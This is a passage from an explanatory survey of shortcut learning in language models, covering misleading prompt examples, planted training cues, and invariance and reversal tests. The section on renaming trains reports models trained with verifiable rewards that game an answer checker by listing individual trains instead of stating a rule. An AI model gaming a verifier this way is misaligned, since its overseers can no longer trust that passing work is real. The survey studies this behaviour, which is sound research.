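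They also tested whether examples in a prompt could undo a length bias from training. They fine-tuned models on 200 examples with the same imbalance, then added 16 demonstrations to the prompt. Randomly chosen demonstrations removed most of the bias. Demonstrations with the opposite imbalance, short where the training examples had been long, gave the model the opposite bias. These results make sense because length still predicts the label in the reversed demonstrations but not in the random ones.

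### Copying the nearest example or applying the definitions

In the tests with trigger words and length, the examples fit the cue and the intended rule equally well. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt that supports only the rule, using made-up words with endings that mark size and number.

| Meaning | Ending |
|---|---|
| small | -il |
| big | -or |
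| one | -um |
| many | -nak |

The prompt shows each ending on a separate word and then shows three of the four combinations. For example, "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The model must then give the form for "big many wug", the combination not shown. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um", which has the ending for "one" instead of "many". The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot memorise them.

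Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers:

P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_correct).

Of 17 models, six had a value of at least 0.70 and so mostly favoured copying. Eight had a value of 0.30 or less, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Removing the closest example made the copied answer less likely, while removing unrelated lines had little effect, so the copied answer came from that example.

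A model might copy an ending from an example even though it can work out the correct form, or because it cannot. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a small model, SmolLM2-360M, not to attend to the ending in the closest example. It still never produced the correct form, so this model, at least, seems to copy because it lacks the ability.

The larger SmolLM2-1.7B learned the ability quickly with practice. Continued training on ordinary text, with 3% of it replaced by documents that define endings and then ask for combinations, lowered P(copy) from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Text that only contained definitions had no such effect. A different set of exercises, in which the model had to use a definition from the text to answer a question, raised its accuracy with made-up category names by 17.6 points on one dataset but did not help with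 the endings. A good result on one test of this kind may therefore be weak evidence of a good result on another.

A model can also change how it uses the prompt before it starts answering correctly. Yang and colleagues blocked OLMo-2-7B from using particular words at different stages of its original training. Early on, blocking the closest example's ending affected the model's preference more than blocking the requested value, such as "many". By 630 billion tokens, the reverse was true. But the model did not beat guessing among the four combinations until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so its score alone would not have revealed the earlier change.

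### Examples of a false rule

Sometimes the examples are consistent and the model understands them, but their rule is false. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 questions about such rules in subjects including physics, history and statistics. In one prompt, a user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which force is mass times final velocity divided by time, then gives three examples that apply it. The question asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that accelerates from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons, but the user's theory gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons.

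The model isn't told that the theory is wrong and has to infer this from the user's description and its own knowledge. Li and colleagues count only the physically correct answer as right. Their "reality rate" is the share of physically correct answers among those that match either the correct rule or the false one.

| | Correct answer | False rule's answer | Neither | Reality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
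| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

These models can calculate an average force, so a lack of physics knowledge does not explain the low scores. The examples had more influence than the user's description of the theory. In tests on Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the reality rate by 29.8 points on average, and removing the description raised it by 7.5.

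It is less clear that the answers are mistakes. In the mechanics prompt, the user defines "motion force" as the object's actual average net force, then asks for the actual average net force. A model could reasonably take this as a request to apply the theory. The prompt also ends with "Answer:", a format that suits a bare number better than an objection. A person who answered 24 might be going along with the user rather than believing the theory. The results show that examples strongly affect which rule models apply, but probably overstate how often models are misled about the facts.

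Training can move this behaviour in either direction. Symbol Tuning, which teaches models to rely on examples by replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, lowered the reality rate of Qwen3-8B from 27.5% to 9.8%. Li and colleagues instead trained models on pairs of prompts where a rule applied in only one. This raised the rate to 34.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 20.5% to 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but made no difference for Qwen3-4B.

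The trained models might have learned to distrust any rule described as private. To check this, Li and colleagues stated outright that the rule applied and described it as either private or official. The trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both versions 96.8% of the time, so the wording alone does not explain its improvement.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Prompting and fine-tuning may favour different shortcuts even when a model learns from the same examples. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two methods on an artificial task. Each item is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs as points, a straight line separates the two labels. The researchers varied the angle of the line and gave Llama 3 8B up to 200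 examples of each label, either in the prompt or as training data.

The two methods reached similar accuracy but made different errors. At an angle of 45 degrees, the label depends roughly on which number is larger. The prompted model tended towards this comparison even when it was not the rule. Its answers fitted a line that was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60 degrees. Fine-tuning also worked better at some angles than others, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker. Confavreux and colleagues think the prompted model's tendency comes from its original training, where comparing two numbers is a common task.

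The order of the labels had a stronger effect. When the examples strictly alternated between the two labels, the prompted model gave every pair it was asked to label the next label in the sequence, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Patterns that took eight examples to repeat had little or no effect. The order test covered only prompting, so we cannot tell whether fine-tuning would have avoided the problem. Fine-tuning does not always protect against planted cues, since Schoch and Ji's models learned the length cue through both prompting and fine-tuning.

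### When the examples fit both the cue and the rule

If the labels strictly alternate, they fit the rule "switch labels each time" as well as they fit the line between the points. The film review prompt would be equally ambiguous without its instruction. From the examples alone, we couldn't call either reading wrong.

Adding examples of the same kind doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the intended rule against the cue are

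odds after the examples = odds before × Π [P(label | rule) / P(label | cue)].

An example that fits both readings equally well contributes a factor of 1, so a hundred of them leave the odds unchanged. But if labels are wrong 5% of the time, a single example on which the readings disagree contributes a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of the reading it fits.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule models favour when the examples in a prompt fit two. They showed two versions of GPT-3 a set of 16 such examples, labelled only 0 or 1, with no instruction. In one prompt, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones were about restaurants. The models then had to label items on which the rules disagreed, such as a positive restaurant review. Both versions usually labelled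 these by sentiment. On language inference, the original GPT-3 often relied on simpler features, such as whether the text came from a government document or a novel, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 usually relied on entailment.

The wording of the prompt and the choice of examples determine what such a result means.

| Prompt | What it contains | What following the cue means |
|---|---|---|
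| Neutral | Examples that fit both readings, with no stated task | The model favours the cue, but has made no error |
| Counterbalanced | Examples in which the cue goes equally often with each label | The model has made an error, and the examples did not teach it the cue |
| Explicit instruction | Ambiguous examples, with the intended rule stated | The model has failed to follow the instruction or cannot apply the rule |

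Si and colleagues tried all three. Excluding sentiment, where the models hardly needed help, text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule on 59.1% of items with the neutral prompt, 68.5% when they changed half the examples so that the cue pointed to the wrong label, and 71.3% when they stated the rule. With the neutral prompt, the model followed the cue on the other 41% of items, but these answers were not clear mistakes. It still gave the cue's answer about 30% of the time with the other two prompts, where that answer was wrong. Some of these were probably ordinary errors on difficult items, which a test without the cue could measure.

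Neither instructions nor counterbalanced examples worked for every feature. When Si and colleagues wanted text-davinci-002 to label sentence pairs by whether the second sentence contained a negation, an instruction raised its success rate from 34.7% to 63.4%, while counterbalanced examples barely helped. For word overlap, counterbalanced examples raised the rate from 39.2% to 51.9%, while an instruction slightly lowered it. A model that fails with one kind of prompt may succeed with the other, so both are worth trying before concluding that the model cannot use the intended rule.

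These models are now old, but clearer examples still help. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identified the task, using the same test questions. One task was to name a particular person associated with a company, such as its founder. A company whose founder is also its chief executive would be an ambiguous example, because it would not show which role the task asks for. The identifying examples gave higher accuracy, and their advantage generally grew as the prompt included more of them.

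## Models trained on data in which a shortcut was planted

Testing a model with a misleading prompt does not control for what the model learned beforehand. Confavreux and colleagues, for example, could only suggest that their model's tendency to compare two numbers came from its original training. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training a model on data in which they have planted a shortcut.

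When we plant a shortcut ourselves, we know the intended rule, the cue and how often the two agree, and we can change one training condition at a time. In the parking example, we could train one model on data where the earlier study always has the same sign as the new one, and another on data where the signs match half the time. If only the first model copies the earlier study's sign, the training data caused the copying. With a model that somebody else trained, we can observe the copying but have to guess at its cause.

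*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the rule and the cue as "statistically indistinguishable" to the model if the cue appears with the right answer in every training item. The experiment then shows which of them a network tends to learn. Planting the shortcut gives researchers more control, but the models are usually small and the data artificial.

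### Simpson's paradox

One such experiment sets correlation against causation. Suppose a school offers tutoring, and most of the students who take it are struggling.

| | Tutored | Not tutored |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling students | 40 students, average score 50 | 10 students, average score 40 |
| Strong students | 10 students, average score 90 | 40 students, average score 80 |
| All students | 50 students, average score 58 | 50 students, average score 72 |

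If the students in each row are otherwise alike, tutoring raises scores by 10 points. Yet tutored students as a whole score 14 points lower, because most of them were struggling to begin with. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Ability is a *confounder* because it affects both who gets tutoring and how they score. If the school assigned tutoring at random, both groups would have the same mix of students, and the averages would be 70 with tutoring and 60 without.

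Inferring the sign of an effect from a correlation is a shortcut. It works when confounding is weak but gives the wrong sign when confounding is strong enough.

### Correlation against intervention

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether small language models take this shortcut even when they have better evidence. The experiment had four steps.

1. Generate artificial "worlds" of 5 to 12 variables linked by cause and effect. In each test world, a hidden variable Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y:

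   X = 0.9 · A · tanh(Z) + noise

   Y = −0.9 · B · tanh(Z) + C · tanh(X) + noise

Here A, B and C set the strength of each link, and tanh is an S-shaped function. In one world, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, but raising X increased Y by about 0.53. Observational records of each world list the variables as they occur naturally, while interventional records list them after an experimenter has set X to a chosen value. The model is given a few records and asked what Y would be if someone set X to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A straight line is then fitted to the five answers. A slope above 0.05 counts as the right sign, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat.

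Xun trained three models with 25.7 million parameters each. The training answers always came from interventions, and the models differed only in the kind of record they saw in training and in the test. All 50 test worlds had a negative correlation and a positive effect.

| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Flat | Reversed | Average slope, as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
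| Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The 29 reversals in the top row are the least surprising. Z is hidden, so observational records alone cannot reveal the effect of X. As Xun points out, the correlation gives the right sign for most pairs of variables in these worlds, so following it is a reasonable guess. The mixed prompts are a better test because they also contained interventional records. The model still reversed the sign in 19 worlds, and doubling the interventional records from two to four did not change that count.

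Perhaps the mixed model had never learned to use interventional records. To check, Xun deleted the observational records from its prompts. In the nine worlds tested this way, the model got seven signs right, and its average slope rose to 0.56 of the true slope. So it could use the interventional records but mostly failed to when observational ones were present. (Xun also traced the effect to particular parts of the network by transplanting internal activity from one prompt to another.)

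The harm grew with the number of observational records. Across 37 worlds, the model reversed one sign when the prompt had one such record, three when it had two, and 11 when it had four.

Xun then kept the number of records at four and changed what they contained, much as the placebo examples did in the economics test.

| Content of the four observational records | Right sign, of 33 worlds | Reversed |
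|---|---|---|
| True values from the same world | 16 | 9 |
| The same values, scrambled to remove the correlation | 20 | 5 |
| True values from another world | 21 | 6 |
| Zeros | 25 | 1 |

Even irrelevant numbers did some harm. The true records did the most harm, as we would expect if the model copies the sign of the correlation, but their extra effect fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that observational records interfere with interventional ones more strongly than the claim that copying the correlation fully explains the interference.

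With observational records in the prompt, Xun raised the share of interventional training answers from 0% to 100%. The average slope went from −0.17 to −0.38, so the extra interventional data made the model predict larger effects in the wrong direction.

The result partly held in a much larger model with 0.93 billion parameters. When trained on mixed records, this model reversed the sign of the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where its answers were readable. When trained on interventional records alone, it reversed the sign in 3 of 50 worlds, but it also gave flat answers in 33, so it had learned less about the effects than the small model had.

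### Why a sign test needs a noise floor

With interventional records alone, the small model still reversed four signs. These reversals may be due to chance, because each record is a single random draw and four draws can slope the wrong way. In Xun's simulation, an ideal program that fits the best straight line to the records got 26% of signs wrong from a single set of four records. Averaging the program's predictions over eight independent sets lowered the error rate to 9%, so Xun used eight sets for the main results.

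This 9% is the test's *noise floor*, the error rate that remains when the reader makes no mistakes. A perfect reader would average 4.5 reversals in 50 worlds, so four reversals are no evidence of a shortcut. Nineteen reversals are evidence of one, because a perfect reader would produce that many less than once in ten million tries. With single draws, a perfect reader would reverse about 13 signs, so 19 reversals would be only weak evidence.

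Tests built on published studies also have a noise floor, because sampling error can give a small effect the wrong sign. That floor is much harder to calculate, since nobody knows the true effects.

### A learned default that effects are positive

The 41 correct signs in the main test don't show that the model was reading the records. The effect was positive in all 50 worlds, so a program that always answered "positive" would have got every sign right.

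Xun tested this on CLadder, an existing set of causal questions based on textbook examples, converted into the same format. Of 50 of these worlds with a confounder, 23 had a positive effect and 27 had a negative one. The model trained only on interventional records gave the wrong sign in 24 of the 27 negative worlds, and the mixed model did so in 25. These effects were hard to read, but a perfect reader would have got only 19% to 45% of the signs wrong.

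We can separate a default from a response to the evidence by fitting

predicted effect = a × true effect + b,

where *b* is what the model predicts when the true effect is zero. It was 0.23 for the interventional model, 0.39 for the mixed model and about zero for the observational one. Xun attributes the default to training, where the effects had always been positive and a standing preference for "positive" had never cost the models anything.

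To remove the default, Xun retrained the models on worlds in which the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative, and flipped the confounding with it so that correlation and effect still disagreed. On worlds like those in training, the interventional model's average slope rose from 0.18 to 0.74 of the true slope, so it was now using the records to determine the sign. The mixed model's slope was close to zero. On CLadder, however, *b* was still about 0.21 for both models. Randomising the signs had removed the default only in worlds like those in training, and Xun does not know why.

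These results come from one author's experiments on one family of artificial worlds. The models had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and never learned English, so we can't infer how a large language model would weigh a survey against a randomised trial. But models may have a similar default on other sign tests. The models in the EconCausal study were also most accurate on positive effects, and a test set with mostly positive answers would hide a preference for answering "positive".

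### Shortcuts in written reasoning

A cue can also appear in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted six such cues in an arithmetic task, which used nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and kept only the last digit of each result. They compared two small models of about 10 million parameters. The full-trace model had all its earlier working in its context, while the recursive model solved each subproblem in a separate context and passed back only the answer.

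One problem had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long subproblem with the result z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1. In training, the researchers chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z, so here Y is 2. The full-trace model could add 1 and 2, or it could copy the 3 from its earlier working. In the test, they chose Y independently of z. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The recursive model had only the 1 and the value of Y at the final step, and it couldn't recover z from the 1 because other digits, such as 7, also give 1.

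Each row below comes from 300 test problems in which the cue no longer matched the answer.

| Planted cue | Recursive model, accuracy | Full-trace model, accuracy | Full-trace model, shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deep subproblem | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number used in a hidden step | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Sum of the first three results in a subproblem | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
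| Sum of the last three results in a subproblem | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Sum of the positions where a result was zero | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer's position was odd or even | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The full-trace model scored at least 99.7% on new problems where the cue still worked, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut. Random answers would match the cue about 10% of the time, or 50% in the last row, where the answer is yes or no. The shortcut rates are far higher, so general confusion can't be the main cause of the errors.

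A low score alone could not have shown that the full-trace model was using a shortcut. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained both models on working of up to 595 tokens. On problems that needed 25% to 50% more working, the full-trace model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%. The full-trace model may have been using a shortcut there too, but the experiment had no planted cue to compare its wrong answers with.

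Yang and colleagues attribute the results to a preference for simple rules. They define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule, so a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits will choose the shortcut. This explanation makes sense for copying a digit but is less convincing for adding up the positions of zeros, which hardly seems simpler than adding two digits, though what is simple for a network may differ from what is simple for us.

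The recursive model did well because the cues were hidden from it, not because it resists shortcuts in general. When the researchers tried a version in which the final step revealed z indirectly, the recursive model could also learn the shortcut, and they left that version out of the comparison. Hiding context prevents shortcuts only if someone knows which parts of the context the answer doesn't depend on.

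### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in language models that had already learned English. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, used sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The models then had to complete facts in the trained pattern, in altered versions of it, and in a pattern from another subject.

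| Model | Trained sentence | Key words replaced by opposites | Random words, same parts of speech | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
| 7B | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13B | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern came from another subject, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models made little use of the sentence's information about the two names.

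Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models rely on syntax. However, the models seem to have needed recognisable wording as well, because their accuracy was very low on sentences that kept the same sequence of parts of speech but used random words.

It is also unclear what the models should have answered. The researchers wrote every pattern as a vague statement that two things are related, so that the wording would not reveal the subject. But a person can be related to a country, an occupation and a university, and in training the pattern was often the only sign of which one to name. A model that names an occupation when given the pattern for occupations has learned the training data correctly. The fall in accuracy shows that the models learned the link between pattern and subject, but it does not show that using this link was a mistake.

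Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using instructions from a public dataset. For a task about the sentiment of tweets, they reworded the instructions with synonyms. They counted an instruction as "in-domain" if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as "cross-domain" if it had not. GPT-4o scored 69% on in-domain instructions and 36% on cross-domain ones, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. However, because of how the instructions were sorted, any model that tends to repeat its successes and failures would show a gap on this test. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on the dataset.

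### Training a model to ignore a cue

If training can teach a model to use shortcuts, it might also teach a model to avoid shortcuts in the examples it sees. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using networks of 80 million parameters trained from scratch to learn from examples. Most of their tasks used images that another network had converted into lists of numbers. In the main task, the model saw up to 512 labelled pictures of birds and had to classify a new picture as a waterbird or a landbird. In 90% of the examples, waterbirds appeared against water and landbirds against land.

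They compared three ways of training. The standard method drew the examples and the question from the same data. The second also shuffled the numbers that represent each picture, using a new order for each set of examples, so that the model could not memorise the task. The third combined this shuffling with balanced questions, in which the background matched the bird only half the time. They also made a harder version of the data by adding a strong background signal to every picture. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

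| Training method | Original pictures | Stronger background signal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Shuffled | 92.6% | 77.5% |
| Shuffled, with balanced questions | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The standard model did about as well with four examples as with 512, so it had memorised the task and was not using the examples. Shuffling forced it to use them. When the background signal was strong, using the examples exposed the model to the misleading pattern, and only balanced questions trained it not to rely on the background.

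Harutyunyan and colleagues took a model trained with balanced questions on the original pictures and tested it on the version with the stronger signal. It got every common combination right and every rare one wrong. The model had learned to ignore the background only as it appeared in training, and it still relied on the same cue when the cue was stronger.

Training on many artificial tasks with different cues helped more. The best of these models reached 92% on the original bird pictures with 256 examples without having trained on that task, but its accuracy was only about 2% when the background signal was strong. On sentence pairs in which negation words were the cue, the balanced method raised accuracy with 512 examples only from about 84% to 88%. Its lead over a simple classifier trained in the ordinary way shrank from 5.5 points with four examples to 0.2 points with 512. Someone must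 also identify the cue in advance, unless the training tasks are artificial.

### From planted cues to deployed models

Larger models with ordinary language training can also pick up planted cues. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 2 or less. When the model was tested on reviews with this pattern reversed, its accuracy fell well below that of a model trained without the cue.

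They recovered most of the loss without changing the reviews or ratings. They added an instruction to the training prompts to give higher ratings to reviews mentioning ambiance, then left it out of the test. Instructions that named an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well. The ambiance instruction probably helped because it already accounted for the pattern, so training did less to build the pattern into the model's general way of rating reviews. The method requires knowing the cue, and the prompts in this experiment listed each review's topics, which made the cue unusually easy to learn.

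Companies' training data can contain cues that they didn't plant deliberately. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a study of Tülu 3, a model with public fine-tuning data. About 250 of its training examples correct a false assumption, such as the one in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 had learned to reject true assumptions in questions with the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

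Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different versions of the data. Removing the examples with false assumptions made the model reject fewer true assumptions, and so did adding examples with true assumptions. It still rejected more than 90% of false assumptions in every case. This is as strong as causal evidence from a planted cue, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect. It also shows that mismatched examples can weaken a shortcut without destroying the behaviour the original examples were meant to teach.

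Later training does not necessarily remove a model's reliance on such cues. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, many questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and most answers used mathematical software that the finished model could not run. Adding LaTeX to other questions, without changing their meaning, made the model write code for that software 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, because it made up the code's output. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

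For closed models, the evidence is weaker. Murray and colleagues built an automated search for prompts that trigger the wrong kind of response, and found examples in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, so something about the question probably triggered a habit of disagreeing. Because the search was designed to find failures, it doesn't measure how common they are in normal use. The researchers also couldn't retrain these models on altered data to find the cause, as they had with Tülu 3.

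## Rewritten questions on which the shortcut and the rule part ways

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still change the questions they give it. In an *invariance test*, the change should keep the right answer the same, while in a *reversal test*, a small change should reverse it. In the parking example, if we replace "raises its fee" with "puts up its fee", the number of cars should still fall. If we replace "raises" with "cuts", the number should rise.

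A model fails an invariance test when its answer changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as the exact wording. It fails a reversal test by giving the same answer after an edit removes the reason for it, either because it didn't use the decisive word or because it couldn't infer what follows from that word.

Passing only one kind of test is weak evidence that a model follows the rule. A program that always answers "fall" passes every invariance test on parking fees, where the rewrite should leave the answer unchanged. A program that changes its answer whenever the text changes passes every reversal test, where the rewrite should flip the answer. It helps to give credit only when a model answers both versions of a question correctly, because random guessing between two answers gets about half of single questions right but only about a quarter of pairs.

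### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the test set on which BERT-base got most of the non-entailing pairs wrong. They suspected that models judge entailment by three rules of thumb, so they wrote sentence pairs on which each rule fails.

| Rule of thumb | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer" |
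| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not entail "The senators contacted the artists" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not entail "The student waited" |

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect these shortcuts, because overlap depends on both sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and other models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The models did very poorly, and the researchers concluded that the models had adopted the three rules.

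They also added most kinds of HANS sentence to the training data and tested the models on the kinds they had left out. BERT then got 57% right on sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", but only 8% on one kind of sentence containing "and", and 0% on the passives. It seems to have learned exceptions for particular kinds of sentence rather than a general rule that word overlap is unreliable.

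In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave HANS items to prompted models as part of a collection called the Shortcut Suite. The matched pairs in the table are those in which the premise entails the hypothesis.

| | Overlap, matched | Overlap, mismatched | Subsequence, matched | Subsequence, mismatched | Constituent, matched | Constituent, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
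| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3% | 97.7% | 88.6% | 48.6% | 77.9% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0% | 42.2% | 99.7% | 6.0% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 39.9% | 83.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 79.2% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 58.2% | 48.5% | 71.6% |

By 2024 simple word overlap no longer misled the better models, but most still had trouble with the other two rules. Asking Llama 3 70B to reason before answering raised its score on mismatched constituent pairs by 60 points but lowered its score on matched pairs by 35, so the average rose only from 47.5% to about 60%. Much of the gain on mismatched pairs came from the model answering "entails" less often.

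Demonstrations can shift a model the other way. With three ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on mismatched subsequence pairs fell from 58.3% to 23.3%, while its accuracy on matched pairs rose from 58.6% to 91.3%. The average barely changed, but someone who looked only at the mismatched pairs would have concluded that the examples made the model much worse at the task.

The rest of the Shortcut Suite consists of invariance tests on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4 got 85.6% of the original pairs right. Its accuracy fell to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added a truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, to 67.4% when they added phrases like "red is red" five times, and to 70.0% when they put the premise into biblical English. GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often after the truisms were added, which points to the old association between negation and contradiction.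 The other two drops are harder to interpret, because repeated phrases could confuse a model without giving it a cue, and the program that rewrote the premises may sometimes have changed their meaning.

### Renaming the trains

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks a single answer twice instead of asking a second question. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe trains to a model, tell it which ones go east, and ask for a rule that explains the difference. Their simplest example has two trains.

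| Original name | Its car | Direction | New name | New name of its car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0, red | East | t1 | c1 |
| train1 | car1, blue | West | t2 | c2 |

One model might give the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. Another might just list each train's direction, such as "train0 goes east" and "train1 goes west". The test has three steps.

1. Check the answer against the original trains. Both the rule and the list pass.
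2. Give every train and car a new name, but keep the colours and directions.
3. Check the same answer again. The rule still works, because t1 has a red car and t2 does not. The list fails, because it contains nothing about t1 or t2.

An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut. The model never sees the new names, so they cannot have confused it. Some models listed the trains openly. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named individual cars, in effect "a train goes east if it has this car, or this one, or this one". Such lists aren't a reasonable reading of the task, since the instructions ask for a pattern in the trains' attributes.

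Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. They were interested in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. The eight models without this training produced no shortcuts, though the researchers had to presume which of OpenAI's models had it. Across all the models, they counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

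| | Real rule found, levels 11–15 | Real rule found, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 74% | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50% | 23% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 26% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 11% | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 11% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
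| GPT-4o (no such training) | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

(The table follows the paper's detailed results, which give totals of 41, 459 and 83 where its text gives 40, 458 and 84.)

GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts, while GPT-5 produced only four. OLMo-3 32B and its 7B version had the same kind of training and produced none, so this training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13.

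Models also have more chances to fall back on a list in harder tasks, because they miss the real rule more often. At levels 6 to 10, GPT-5 nano missed the rule in about 65 of 250 tasks and gave a list in 37 of those, or 57%. At levels 16 to 20, it missed the rule in about 243 tasks and gave a list in 184 of those, or 76%. The share of misses in which it gave a list therefore rose much less than the number of lists, which grew about fivefold.

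The effect of reasoning effort is better supported. In the ten harder levels, GPT-5 mini missed the real rule about 415 times at low effort and never gave a list that passed. At high effort it missed the rule about 205 times, but gave a list that passed in 82 of those cases (40%).

To test whether the reward could cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo-3 7B on these tasks. The only difference was that the first copy's reward depended on the check with the original names and the second's on the check after renaming. In the first copy, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score with the original names kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

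The comparison identifies the cause, just as planting a cue in training data does. But it covers only one pair of training runs, with a fairly small model and one type of puzzle, so we don't know how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### Similar wording, opposite causal answers

In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) apply the reversal design to questions about cause and effect. A monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams. So the answer is "no" when the question is whether higher umbrella sales will cause jams during the monsoon, and "yes" when it is whether the monsoon will cause both. Wang and colleagues put one question from each such pair in the training data and the other in the test. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get every test question wrong.

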